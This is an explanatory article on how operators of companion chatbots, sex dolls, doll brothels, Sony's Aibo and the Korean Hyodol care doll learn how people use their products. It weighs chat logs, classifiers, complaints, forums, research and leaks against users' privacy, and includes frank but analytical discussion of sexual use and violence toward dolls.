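# How operators of companion robots, dolls and chatbots learn from unexpected use

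## Companion products and how their makers learn what people do with them

A companion product is a robot, doll, toy or chatbot that people treat as a friend, partner, pet or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it as one. Its operator is the company that runs it or rents it out and sets the rules for its use. A chatbot's operator may be a small firm using an AI model that a much larger firm built. Operators differ widely in how much they can learn about what people do with their products. The maker of a doll without electronics learns almost nothing about how it is used after the sale, while the operator of a chatbot can usually keep the text of every conversation.

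The question of who may read what people tell a machine dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's own words back into questions. In the sessions Weizenbaum described in his 1966 paper, a user typed a statement at a terminal and the program typed a reply. It scanned the statement for keywords, chose one by rank, and applied a rule attached to that keyword. "Everybody" ranked above "I", as David Berry explains in *The Limits of Computation*, so a complaint about everybody could draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA returned the sentence with the pronouns changed.

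Joseph Weizenbaum let students and colleagues try his chatbot, ELIZA, in his office while he watched. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, they told it about problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained that the program understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that he was "startled to see how quickly and how very deeply" people became involved. He also wrote that when he suggested he might set up the system so that he could read everyone's conversations afterwards, users protested that this would be spying. He took the protest as evidence that they were "conversing with the computer as if it were a person".

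The story has changed in the retelling. In Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, users refuse to let Weizenbaum record their sessions. In a version on a Seton Hill University page, his secretary is outraged to learn that he already has logs of every conversation. That version seems to combine two anecdotes, because in Weizenbaum's own 1967 article she types a few sentences and asks him to leave, with no mention of logs. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, found several versions of ELIZA's most famous conversation, some of them edited by hand, and wondered whether the women in these stories were composites. They later added that they believed they had the secretary's name. The evidence for the protest over recording is mainly Weizenbaum's recollection ten years later.

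If Weizenbaum remembered correctly, ELIZA's users objected more to someone reading their conversations than to the conversations being recorded. The sessions were printed on paper anyway, and some transcripts survive in MIT's archives. But without a collection of conversations, Weizenbaum could learn only by watching people use the program, and his secretary would not continue while he stood there.

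### What "unexpected" can mean

Companies often describe a use of their product as unexpected, which can mean that the designers did not intend it, did not predict it, or knew about it and had not said so. The chatbot ELIZA is a useful case for telling these meanings apart.

Weizenbaum certainly did not intend ELIZA to be a confidant. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that he built it as a platform for experiments on how people interpret, and misinterpret, a machine that seems to understand them, rather than as a chatbot. Weizenbaum outlined such experiments but never ran them.

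It is less clear whether he predicted that people would confide in the program. In a 1962 article on making a computer appear intelligent, he proposed measuring a programmer's success by the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by how long they stayed fooled, so he expected an illusion. But he later said he had not foreseen that very short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

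Shrager also suspects that Weizenbaum had already watched people talk intimately to ELIZA when he wrote the 1966 paper, but left this out. Shrager infers this from the paper's opening, where Weizenbaum promises to strip the program of its magic and adds that "few programs ever needed it more". The inference is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper does report that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but the story of the secretary did not appear in print until 1967.

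The distinction matters because each case calls for a different remedy. An operator that foresaw a use it never wanted needs a rule against it and perhaps a design change. Better information about what users do helps only an operator that failed to foresee the use. If a company knew and kept quiet, more monitoring would add to what it knows about its users but wouldn't make it disclose any of it. Outsiders can seldom tell these cases apart at the time, and a company under criticism has a reason to say it was surprised.

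### How common companion use is

Using chatbots as companions is common enough that no operator of a popular chatbot can now plausibly claim not to have thought of it. Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% said they had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

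Such figures vary widely with the definition used. A survey by Common Sense Media, a US group that assesses media and technology for children, found that 72% of American teenagers used AI companions, which it defined as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you ...". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this definition includes ChatGPT and Claude, which are general-purpose assistants not sold mainly as companions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots.

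Counts taken from conversations differ considerably from the survey results. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The surveys count people and the analysis counts messages, so both can be right. If a third of users gave 6% of their messages to personal matters, and the rest gave none, the total would be 2%. An operator that looked only at message shares could easily dismiss as negligible something that millions of people do.

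### What an operator can see from inside

Trust and safety is the part of a company that sets rules for use, detects breaches and acts on them. David Sullivan heads the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body. In *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode with Frazier and Iyer, he described the field as dealing with "unwanted content and behavior" on digital services. It developed on bulletin boards and social networks, where users can report posts they see from other users. A chatbot conversation usually has no second person who could complain, so operators have more reason to read the conversations themselves.

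A chat log is the stored text of what user and product wrote to each other. Logs come closest to a full record of use. Operators can use them to count how many accounts do something, how often and at what hour, and can divide by a known total to get rates. Logs miss use that leaves no stored text, don't distinguish between people who share an account, and stop when the user closes the app. They also contain everything a person confided, which staff, courts and thieves can reach for as long as the company keeps it.

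Nobody can read all of that, so operators use classifiers, software that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as "possible self-harm". A classifier looks for what somebody has defined, so it is poor at discovering uses that nobody had thought of. It also wrongly flags some harmless conversations, which are called false positives. How much these matter depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among all users or conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 involves real danger, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it will catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct, even though the classifier sounds accurate.

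Someone may then have to read the 10,000 flagged conversations. Human reviewers, who may be staff or contractors, can often tell a short story from a plan. But they mostly see what the classifier passed to them, so they rarely see the dangerous conversations it missed, and in this example they would read about 110 harmless private conversations for every dangerous one. Users mind this as much as Weizenbaum's users did. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* records that players of the text game AI Dungeon were angry to learn in 2021 that moderators read their private stories. Aggregate analysis, in which software reports totals and themes without showing staff the individual texts, avoids most of the reading but can't help a particular person in danger.

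Even a complete log does not show why users wrote what they did. The same declaration of love to a chatbot may come from a lonely widower, a novelist trying out dialogue or a teenager testing the chatbot. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, makes a related point in the conversation with Frazier and colleagues. His team could reduce its counts of hate speech and bullying to low numbers, partly because the company itself had defined what counted, but people kept reporting harms that the definitions did not cover. His example is the remark "nice sweater", which breaks no rule but may be bullying, depending on a history that the platform cannot see. Iyer advises asking users what happened to them. Their answers are imperfect too, but he thinks they reflect the harm much more accurately than counts of broken rules do.

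### What users volunteer

From complaints and reviews, an operator can learn what annoyed or frightened people enough to write, in their own words and often with a reason, but not how common those experiences are. If *N* people use a product, a share *p* of them have some experience, and a share *r* of those write in about it, the operator receives *N* × *p* × *r* complaints. Even if it knows *N*, it cannot separate *p* from *r*. Two hundred complaints from a million users could come from 200 affected people who all wrote in, or from 20,000 of whom one in a hundred did.

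The value of *r* also varies by use and over time. People readily write about a wrong charge on their card but rarely about sex with a doll, so operators cannot use complaints to rank a product's uses by how common they are. A news story can double the number of letters without any change in what people do. Contented users, small children and people who fear ridicule rarely write. Those who do write usually give a name or an account, which links them to something they may have told nobody else.

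User forums are better than complaints for learning why people use a product as they do, because people there explain themselves at length to others who share the habit. An attentive operator may learn of a new use from a forum before any classifier has a category for it. But forums are a worse guide than complaints to how common a use is. One enthusiast may post forty times, silent readers leave no trace, and often nobody knows how many owners the forum draws its members from. People write for their fellow users, usually under a pseudonym, and posts that staff can read are generally open to employers, relatives and reporters too.

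If a physical product doesn't connect to the internet, its operator may learn how people use it almost entirely from repairs and returns. Wear and damage show how someone handled the product, and a letter in the box may show what it meant to them. Repair staff never see products that didn't break, that owners mended at home, or that owners were too embarrassed to post. Each parcel comes with an address, along with any bodily traces on the product and any data stored in its memory.

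### What comes from outside

Outside researchers can ask people about things that usage logs don't record, and can follow them when they are not using the product. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group reported less loneliness and spent more time with other people, although 84.4% of the participants had named productivity as their most frequent use. The effect on loneliness was small, but it could not have been found in ChatGPT's logs, which only cover the time people spend using it. Surveys and experiments miss people who decline to take part, and researchers can rarely establish causes from a single survey. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers, quoted by Gault, said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI or AI led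 to loneliness. Participants at least know they are being studied, though a dataset prepared carelessly can still identify them.

Journalists find individual cases, often ones that the operator had missed or preferred not to discuss, and they can talk to the family as well as the user. They tend to choose strange or terrible cases, so ordinary use goes largely unreported and the number of articles about a use doesn't show how common it is. Coverage also exposes the people it describes, sometimes after they have died and have no say in it.

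In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which makes litigation one of the few ways to establish that an operator knew of a use before admitting it. Few users sue, because doing so takes a serious injury, a lawyer who will accept the case and a willingness to be cross-examined about one's private life. A settlement may also end the case before the company discloses any documents. The plaintiff's chat logs can become evidence, and so can those of other users if the court wants a comparison.

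Data leaks reveal what people typed or said when they did not expect an audience, and how much data the company kept. Users do not choose whether to be in a leak, so the data can be free of the self-selection bias found in complaints, but it covers only the exposed records, which may come from one server or one month. Leaks are also the worst of these channels for users, because nobody has consented to the disclosure or removed the names, and the operator cannot recall the copies.

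## Sex dolls: owners' attachments and what doll brothels see

A silicone doll without electronics records nothing, so its maker knows little beyond what the buyer ordered, including the choice of face, body and genitals. After delivery, the maker hears only from owners who get in touch, and many would rather ask each other. Langcaster-James and Bentley (2018) surveyed 83 members of two online doll forums for *Beyond the Sex Doll*, and 69% said they used forums for advice on maintaining a doll. Outsiders learn mostly from researchers who have questioned owners and from a few brothels that rent dolls by the hour.

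### What owners say they do

Langcaster-James and Bentley, both anthropologists at Durham University, advertised their 22-question survey on the forums for two months. Nine in ten respondents were men, most of them middle-aged, and 70% lived in North America. Sex was part of the relationship with the doll for 77%, but only 14% said the relationship was purely sexual. From a list of words for the doll, 44% chose "lover", 43% "companion" and 4% "prostitute". In their written answers, 57% mentioned some form of companionship unprompted.

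Photography was a common hobby among owners. One man had five dolls, thought of the first as his partner and used the others mostly as models. Owners bought clothes for their dolls, did their hair and make-up, and watched television beside them. One played Tetris against the computer while pretending the doll was his opponent, and usually let her win. Another described waking his doll when he got home and hearing what she had dreamed. Some of this care is also upkeep, since silicone needs cleaning. One owner listed cleaning the doll's skin along with massages and combing her hair. Dehnert's doctoral dissertation (2024), based on 47 interviews with 29 owners and users, also examined care as part of these relationships.

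The anthropologists Langcaster-James and Bentley proposed the word "allodoll" for a doll that stands in for a social relationship, because they thought "sex doll" misdescribed what they had found. Their sample cannot show how common such relationships are. People who keep a doll in a cupboard and use it as a sex toy have less reason to join a forum about dolls, and over half of the respondents had been members for at least two years. About one in seven did not own a doll. Langcaster-James and Bentley also cite an earlier survey by Sarah Valverde, in which 70% of owners said their primary purpose was sex. Both results can be true, because someone who buys a doll for sex may come to treat it as a companion.

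Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss surveyed 217 doll users with an average age of about 43. Dolan (2022) reports in *Researchers "astonished" by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls* that about half described the doll either as an ideal partner to whom they felt attached or as a temporary substitute for a human one. The other half said it was merely a sex toy. The first half includes people who were only waiting for a human partner, so the headline about "ideal" partners overstates the finding a little.

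In long interviews, mostly over audio calls, nine men gave researchers reasons for owning a doll that a tick-box survey would miss. Several valued the doll because it could not criticise them or leave. One was paralysed and thought that no woman would accept his incontinence. The men tended to call the doll "she" when they talked about cuddling, and some switched to "it" when they talked about sex. Some hid their dolls from friends, colleagues or fellow churchgoers, so manufacturers might not hear from customers like these unless they ask.

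Sellers seem to have learned that some owners value dolls for companionship. Langcaster-James and Bentley noted that some retailers had begun to advertise the non-sexual benefits of their dolls, so these retailers can hardly consider companionship an unexpected use.

### Whether owners are more aggressive

Critics of sex dolls fear that men who can do anything to a lifelike female body will come to treat women the same way. Defenders reply that a doll gives violent fantasies a harmless outlet. Others think dolls have no effect on violence. The same dispute arises over people who hit robots or insult chatbots.

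*Exploring the Psychological Characteristics and Risk-related Cognitions of Individuals Who Own Sex Dolls* (Harper, Lievesley and Wanless, 2022) compared 158 men who owned adult-looking dolls with 135 men who owned none. Each man read descriptions of rape, sexual assault and harassment and imagined himself as the perpetrator. He then rated, on seven-point scales, how aroused he would be, how much he would enjoy it and whether he would do the same. The average of these ratings was his score for "sexual aggression proclivity".

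In a simple comparison, owners and non-owners did not differ in their proclivity to sexual aggression. Owners scored higher on seeing women as sex objects, on sexual entitlement and on seeing women as unknowable, by about 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The better-known finding, that owners were less inclined to sexual aggression, comes from a statistical model that controlled for all the other measures. In that model, each extra point of proclivity was associated with roughly half the odds that a man was an owner (odds ratio 0.52).

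That result supports the harmless-outlet theory less than it appears to. Owners had lower proclivity scores than non-owners only among men who scored low on two beliefs, that the world is dangerous and that men cannot control their sex drive. Among men with average or high scores on those beliefs, owners and non-owners did not differ. If dolls worked as an outlet, one would expect the effect to be clearest in the men with the riskier beliefs.

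The owners answered advertisements that presented the study as a test of whether public beliefs about doll owners were accurate, which gave them a reason to make a good impression. The researchers dropped 32 people who had left the aggression questions blank. They also excluded men who owned only childlike dolls, so the results don't apply to them. They didn't ask what kind of doll each man had, so the sample could include owners of anything from inflatables to robots. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study* argues that disputed definitions, such as what counts as a doll, have made the whole field imprecise.

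Desbuleux and Fuss looked at attitudes and found a weak link in the other direction. Users who attributed more human qualities to their doll were slightly more likely to objectify women or feel hostile towards them, but only if they considered themselves in a relationship with the doll. Dolan quotes Desbuleux as saying the link may not be causal. About 70% of users said dolls had not changed how they saw women, 6% reported a change for the better and 2.3% a change for the worse. Nearly 10% said they had become less interested in women. These figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of how their own attitudes have changed.

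Accounts of owners from the same kind of forum also conflict on violence. Langcaster-James and Bentley reported that the owners they surveyed rarely if ever mentioned it. Roper, who campaigns against the dolls, says in her talk *Caitlin Roper presents Sex Dolls, Robots and Woman Hating at FiLiA* that after months of reading forums she found some owners who admitted they had bought a doll mainly to practise violence. The survey's respondents knew that researchers would read their answers, and a forum official had checked the questions beforehand. The men Roper read were writing for each other, so they may have been franker, but "some" owners could mean a few or several hundred.

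On this evidence, doll owners as a group don't appear to be more dangerous than other men, though some hold worrying views about women. There is no good evidence that a doll makes a violent man safer. Both research teams said that studies would have to follow people over time to establish cause. Harper and colleagues suggested recruiting buyers through manufacturers or shops at the moment of purchase and questioning them again at intervals. The purchase is the one event that the maker of a silent doll reliably knows about.

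### What brothels learn from rented dolls

A doll brothel gets its dolls back after every customer. Evelyn Schwarz opened Bordoll in Dortmund in April 2017, after struggling to find German-speaking women for her bondage and sadomasochism studio. A year later she had twelve dolls, and customers paid €80 an hour to take one to a room. She told Deutsche Welle that five to twelve people came each day and that 70% of her customers had returned (Winter, 2018, *Inside Bordoll, a German sex-doll brothel*).

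Schwarz described two kinds of customer whom a manufacturer would never have met. Some had dangerous sexual fantasies. "Better to be violent with a doll than with a woman," she said of them. Others seemed to grow fond of a particular doll, came every week and were sad when it broke. She did not say how many customers were in either group. She had a business to defend, but little to gain by telling a reporter that some of her customers were violent.

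Schwarz showed the reporter two dolls with torn silicone and cracks around the genitals, which she was selling second-hand, and said that a doll lasted about six months. If customers had used her twelve dolls equally, each doll would have had roughly 75 to 180 customers in that time. That much ordinary use could crack silicone, so the damage does not necessarily mean that customers were rough. The same figures suggest that the brothel could afford the damage rough customers did. Even 75 customers would have brought in €6,000, before rent and wages, from a doll that had cost €1,000 to €2,000.

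Schwarz's defence assumes that a man who is violent with a doll would otherwise have been violent with a woman. Kathleen Richardson, who co-founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, told Winter that sexual violence against a doll that represents a human is unacceptable in itself and possibly a sign of other problems. Laura Bates, a British writer on sexism, objects by analogy in Marie Claire Australia's *The Dark Side of AI*: nobody would give would-be murderers lifelike robots to stab. The analogy shows how strange the service is, but not whether it leads to more attacks or fewer. A brothel owner can't tell either, because she sees only what a customer did to the doll.

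### Cybrothel and the slashed clothes

Bordoll closed in 2023, which left Cybrothel in Berlin as the only doll brothel in Germany, according to The Berliner's *Cybrothel*. The filmmaker Philipp Fussenegger and two partners started it as an art project in 2020 and turned it into a business the next year. Cybrothel surveys its clients and says that most are in relationships and don't consider a visit infidelity. If so, its clients differ from the owners on the forums, most of whom were single or divorced.

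Screenshot Media quotes Fussenegger's rule for refusing requests, "No kids and no animals", and his statement that "We are not the place to tailor to dark fantasies." His refusal concerning children is partly a matter of law, since German criminal law prohibits the sale, purchase and possession of childlike sex dolls. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected two challenges to that ban (*Unsuccessful constitutional complaints challenging criminal law provisions*, 2026). Bates tested his statement about dark fantasies.

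Bates booked a visit to Cybrothel under cover in 2024 and asked for the doll to be waiting in slashed and ripped clothing. Staff did so "without question", she writes in Marie Claire Australia. Looking closely, she found that one of the doll's labia "seemed to have been torn off". A review of her book in the New Statesman (2025) omits the "seemed". The clothes are good evidence that Cybrothel would stage at least one violent-looking scene on request. The damage is weaker evidence of violence, because Bates could not know whether a client had attacked the doll or many clients had worn it out. Fussenegger has answered critics with a general denial that Cybrothel encourages criminal sexual violence. That leaves open why staff prepared the clothes and whether he counts ripped clothing as a dark fantasy.

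Bates's order also shows how little an operator can learn about a person from a request. In Cybrothel's booking records she would have looked like a client with a taste for violence, but she was a feminist author doing research. An operator that reported or banned people for such requests would have been wrong about her. It could still refuse the request, because that doesn't require judging the person who makes it.

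Screenshot Media reports that in 2022 Cybrothel sued a man who had torn one of its dolls to pieces. The brothel could identify the damage and a culprit without having recorded anything he said, but its lawsuit concerned the broken doll, not his intentions towards people.

### When the doll can talk

Before Cybrothel's dolls had any AI, a human performer spoke for them from a control room to clients who paid for the full service. A biography of Alexis Smiley Smith, one of the founders, in Sexology Supervisors' *Having Sex with a Doll* (2024) calls this "analogue AI". The performer heard what clients said in real time and could notice distress or a threat. Clients gave up some privacy, but they knew that somebody was listening.

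Cybrothel later added dolls that use AI to converse. Fussenegger told the BBC in *Concern rises over AI in adult entertainment* that a machine is often easier to confide in than a person, "because it doesn't judge". Customers can also exchange messages with a doll before they visit, and Bates worries that this may lead them to think of the doll as sentient. The operator can learn from these messages why a customer made a request or came back, which it can't learn from damage to a doll. But if it keeps the messages, it holds a sexual record of a client who chose a machine to avoid being judged.

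Speech also makes the company responsible for how the doll responds. Somebody has to decide whether a talking doll protests, encourages its owner or changes the subject when he hits it. In Ms. Magazine's *What Happens When Sex Dolls Can Talk?* (2024), Matt McMullen, then the public face of the American manufacturer RealDoll, says that buyers could turn the "talkative" trait down to zero. One of his engineers wanted "full control" of what the company's talking doll, Harmony, knew and said. Carlotta Rigotti, a legal scholar at Leiden University, argues in Mare's *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless* that dolls that learn from their users may normalise violence against women.

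Buyers have often had trouble finding out what happens to the things they say to their dolls. The Mozilla Foundation's *Realdoll X* found that the app for RealDoll's talking doll used the phone's microphone and tracked its location. The reviewers could not find a privacy policy for the app, and the company did not answer their questions. RealDoll's *How can we help you?* page assures customers that "All data is encrypted", which does not tell them whether the company can read it. Another seller told the foundation, for its review *Sex Doll Genie*, that it had no privacy terms for its talking doll because it had not made the doll's AI system.

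RealDoll now promises to see very little of how owners use its next dolls. In *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026), Sue Ennis, who became the company's president in March 2026, said the dolls will remember their owners, keep the same personality in a phone app, and cost $21,000 to $24,000. Some will be able to give lessons about consent. Ennis said that conversations stay on the owner's device and that the company does not read them. It would be able to see only how many times the owner physically interacted with the doll.

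Silent dolls have never sent their makers even that much data, and many owners would consider the count private. RealDoll could not learn from it whether an owner was tender or violent, or whether he had told the doll that he wanted to die. The company will still have to ask owners what they do with the new dolls, and it has started with twelve who are testing the first ones.

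## Companion robots: Sony's Aibo and the Korean care doll Hyodol

Sony wanted people to grow fond of Aibo, the robot dog it launched in 1999, whose name means "companion" or "partner" in Japanese. The dogs expressed emotions, developed slowly and went through an exasperating adolescence. Sony repaired broken dogs at what it called a clinic, and Aibo's chief designer, Koji Kageyama, said that some owners missed their dogs dearly while they were in "hospital", according to Scientific American's *Teaching Robot Dogs New Tricks*. The repair service thus showed Sony that customers had become attached to the dogs, as it had intended. Sony was less pleased when owners began to rewrite the dogs' software.

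### AiboPet and the copyright demand

The early Aibos did not send Sony data on how owners used them, but the company could read the websites where owners exchanged programs. A hobbyist known as AiboPet ran one of these sites, AiboHack.com. He had broken the encryption on Aibo's software and written programs that let owners teach the dog to dance, speak, obey wireless commands and share the colour video from its camera. He gave the programs away, and they worked only with Sony's hardware and software. The American Prospect reported that hobbyists had made Aibo dance to Madonna's "Vogue" and used it as a small surveillance camera.

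On 26 October 2001, Sony's robot division wrote to AiboPet that he had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that largely forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The letter used his real name, according to South China Morning Post's *Sony finds itself in dog house over Aibo site ban*. He took the programs down and complained loudly. Thousands of owners then organised a boycott and sent Sony petitions. They were some of its best customers, who often had several Aibos and bought each new official program for about $150. One cancelled an order for memory sticks and dropped plans to buy a son an Aibo for Christmas. By 23 November, Sony had agreed to let AiboPet put most of the programs back.

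Sony had encrypted the software, so it had clearly foreseen that people might tamper with it, but it seems to have misjudged how much owners valued the results. In their protests, owners told Sony which programs they liked and what they would stop buying, which it could not have worked out from sales figures. Sony still could not tell from the letters how many ordinary owners had ever installed one of AiboPet's programs.

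AiboPet believed that the protest had a major influence on Sony. USENIX's *CHALLENGING INNOVATIONS*, a set of conference slides on copyright law, also attributes Sony's retreat to bad publicity, though it suggests that AiboPet may have had a legal defence. Sony said only that it had been trying to protect its copyright. The protest is the most likely explanation, because Sony reversed itself in four weeks, which is fast for a large company.

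In 2002, Sony went further and offered owners OPEN-R, a free kit for writing their own programs. Neowin's *Sony Loosens Leash on AIBO Robot Dog* called this an about-face. Programmers could use the kit to move the dog's joints, read its sensors and take pictures with its camera. They could give their programs away but not sell them, according to *What is OPEN-R?*, a list of questions and answers. Sony thus gave up control over what the dog did but kept the market for Aibo software to itself. Its arrangement with AiboPet also let it adapt and sell his programs. He thought Sony's products already used many of his ideas, and said he was flattered.

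Other makers had accepted hacking without a dispute. Lego raised no objection when hobbyists hacked its Mindstorms robot kits, as long as they kept Lego's trademarks out of the names of their programs. Tiger Electronics had sealed the processor of its Furby toy in epoxy resin to discourage hackers. When someone began selling a program for hacked Furbies anyway, the company decided that it could not control what people did with the toys after buying them. Tiger earned nothing from extra software, so it had less to lose than Sony.

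### What owners wrote about their dogs

Researchers could read Aibo owners' online forums as easily as Sony could. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings. These came from three forums, according to the researchers' university (University of Washington, 2002), and from 182 adult owners, according to *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009). The researchers sorted what people wrote into five broad categories and counted the share of participants who had written about Aibo in each way.

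| Category | What belonged in it | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Technological essences | Aibo as a machine | 75% |
| Lifelike essences | Aibo as having eyes or ears, or as resembling a live dog | 49% |
| Mental states | Aibo as having intentions or feelings | 60% |
| Social rapport | Aibo as a companion or family member | 59% |
| Moral standing | Aibo as deserving respect, having rights or being open to blame | 12% |

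The abstract says only that participants "seldom" attributed moral standing to Aibo. The 12% figure comes from the paper itself, as quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022).

If 75% of participants described Aibo as a machine and 60% described it as having a mind, at least 35% must have done both. These people knew they owned a machine. One wrote of caring about the dog "as a pal, not as a cool piece of technology". Owners who modified the dog could be just as attached to it. Genie Boutchia of Plymouth, Massachusetts, used AiboPet's programs to give her Aibo custom sounds and teach it to dance. She told The Christian Science Monitor (*If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*) that she felt guilty when she played with her two newer Aibos and neglected an older one, Lila, although she knew Lila didn't care. She refused to sell Lila when a buyer offered $850.

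The percentages are weak evidence about Aibo owners in general. Sony sold about 150,000 Aibos, and the forum members, like those who discussed their dolls online, were probably keener than most owners. Participants also wrote about 35 postings each on average, so there were many chances for a stray remark about a happy or sulking dog to raise the percentages. The figure for moral standing may instead be too low, because nobody on the forums was asking whether Aibo had rights, and an owner who believed it did might never have mentioned it.

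Sony could have done such a study itself without collecting any new data from its customers.

### The end of repairs and the temple funerals

Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006 and stopped repairing it in July 2014, according to The Independent, by which time it had run out of spare parts. According to *Japan's Robots*, requests to mend Aibos came from all over Japan to A-Fun, a company that former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu had founded to repair Sony devices no longer under warranty. A-Fun held a funeral for Aibos that were beyond saving before taking parts from them.

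The funerals took place at Kofukuji, a 450-year-old Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. In January 2015 a priest prayed for 19 Aibos, and in April 2018 NHPR reported a ceremony for 114. In a letter quoted by The Jakarta Post (2018), one owner was relieved that somebody would pray for the dog. Another, who had cried over deciding to say goodbye, asked A-Fun to help other Aibos. Norimatsu said the ceremony returned the dogs' souls to their owners, leaving machines whose parts he could use.

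The funerals are better evidence of grief than of a belief that the robots were alive. The priest, Bungen Oi, made the broader claim that "All things have a bit of soul", and Japanese temples also hold services for old dolls and sewing needles. An owner could want a prayer for an Aibo and still agree with most of the forum members, who did not speak of it as having rights. The funerals are also evidence of a practical problem that Sony created when it encouraged people to treat a product as a pet and then stopped supplying the parts that kept it working.

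Sony also lost a source of information when it closed its clinic, because owners now took their broken dogs to A-Fun and told A-Fun why they wanted them back. The dogs failed one at a time, whereas users of the chatbot Replika later grieved over a software change that affected them all at once.

### The 2018 Aibo and the Illinois exclusion

The Aibo that Sony brought to the United States in 2018 has a camera in its nose, recognises faces and connects to the internet. Sony (2018) sold the first edition for $2,899.99, including three years of its "AI Cloud Plan". The dog maps its surroundings to find its charger and avoid furniture, and stores this information in its own memory and in the cloud. Its Aibo Patrol feature logs its encounters with each face it recognises (Robotics Law Journal, 2019). In 2001, owners needed a hobbyist's software to use an Aibo as a surveillance camera.

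Sony can now learn a good deal about how people treat Aibo without listening to them. The robot dog hears commands through its microphones but does not send recordings to the cloud, according to a CNET report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sony can still see how the dog responds to commands and other interactions. It could presumably find out which tricks people request most often and when they lose interest, but not what they confide to the dog.

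Sony does not sell this Aibo in Illinois or allow people to use it there. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get informed written consent before collecting biometric information, including face scans. Owners could sign a form when they set up the dog, but JD Supra's *Biometric Data Privacy* argues that getting permission from everyone who meets the dog would be difficult if not impossible. The dog would also have to scan a visitor's face to check whether that visitor had agreed to be scanned.

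Not every lawyer thought Sony had to stay out of Illinois. Justin Kay, a law partner in Chicago interviewed in Faegre Drinker's *Want This Cute Robot Dog?* (2018), said complying with the law was not particularly complicated. But compliance seems harder for a robot that approaches any visitor to the house than for an employer that scans its staff's fingerprints. Sony could perhaps have sold a version in Illinois with face recognition switched off, but that would have removed part of what made the dog seem to know its owner.

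The risk grew soon after the launch. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue under the law without showing any actual injury. Sidley (2019), a law firm, expected more class actions to follow because the law sets fixed damages for each violation. Sony had made its original decision four months before the ruling, but the ruling gave it a strong reason to stick to it. By 2024, Sony was also excluding Baltimore (Sony, 2024). The Illinois law protected guests there by keeping the dog out of the state, but it didn't protect guests elsewhere, who may not realise that the dog remembers them.

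Sony learned from the AiboPet affair and now offers official tools for programming the new dog, including a simple one in which beginners drag blocks around a screen. Owners can teach the dog tricks, but The Robot Report notes that they can't use the tools to change its emotions, character or mood.

### Hyodol, a doll that needs its owner

Hyodol is a soft, childlike talking doll made by a South Korean start-up of the same name. Local governments give it to older people who live alone. In an AFP report carried by Malay Mail (2026), the doll greets a user with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day," and asks her to take it along next time. It also asks people to pat its head, hold its hand and share their snacks, although it cannot eat. The company deliberately made the doll dependent because many older Koreans spent their lives in gruelling work to provide for their families,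 and suffer when they feel that nobody needs them any more.

The authorities also hand out such devices because of "lonely deaths", in which someone dies alone and lies undiscovered for an extended period. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 of them in 2024, the highest number since records began in 2017. The company counts about 14,500 Hyodols in use, some owned and some rented, according to the same AFP report in Inquirer.

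Hyodol sends information out of the home in several ways. In one version, a user can send an emergency message to the phone of a guardian or official by holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds (Smart City Korea, *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*). This works only if the user can reach the doll. A newer version runs on ChatGPT and has sensors that can alert the family to an emergency without the user's help. It also monitors users' mental state and sends carers reports on those who need assistance, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). These reports help carers who can't visit every client daily decide whom to see first.

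If a single Hyodol model both asks people to hold its hand and treats a long squeeze as a call for help, the most affectionate users will raise the most false alarms just by doing what it asks. That may be tolerable, since a missed fall could be fatal. Even if every Hyodol in the country sent one false alarm a year, the total would be about forty a day, spread over many districts, and a phone call would settle most of them. But officials who get several false alarms from the same woman may be slower to answer her next call for help.

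### What recipients do with the doll

Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone in Yongin, south of Seoul, spends her days with her Hyodol. It sings to her when she is bored and reminds her to eat and take her medication. She says she prefers it to people (Arab News, *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026). She told Ma and Van Trieste that it is "better than my daughter", because it is right next to her while her daughter lives far away (*S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*). Another user, Kim, exchanges thanks with her doll, which tells her that it loves her (The Star, *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, 2026).

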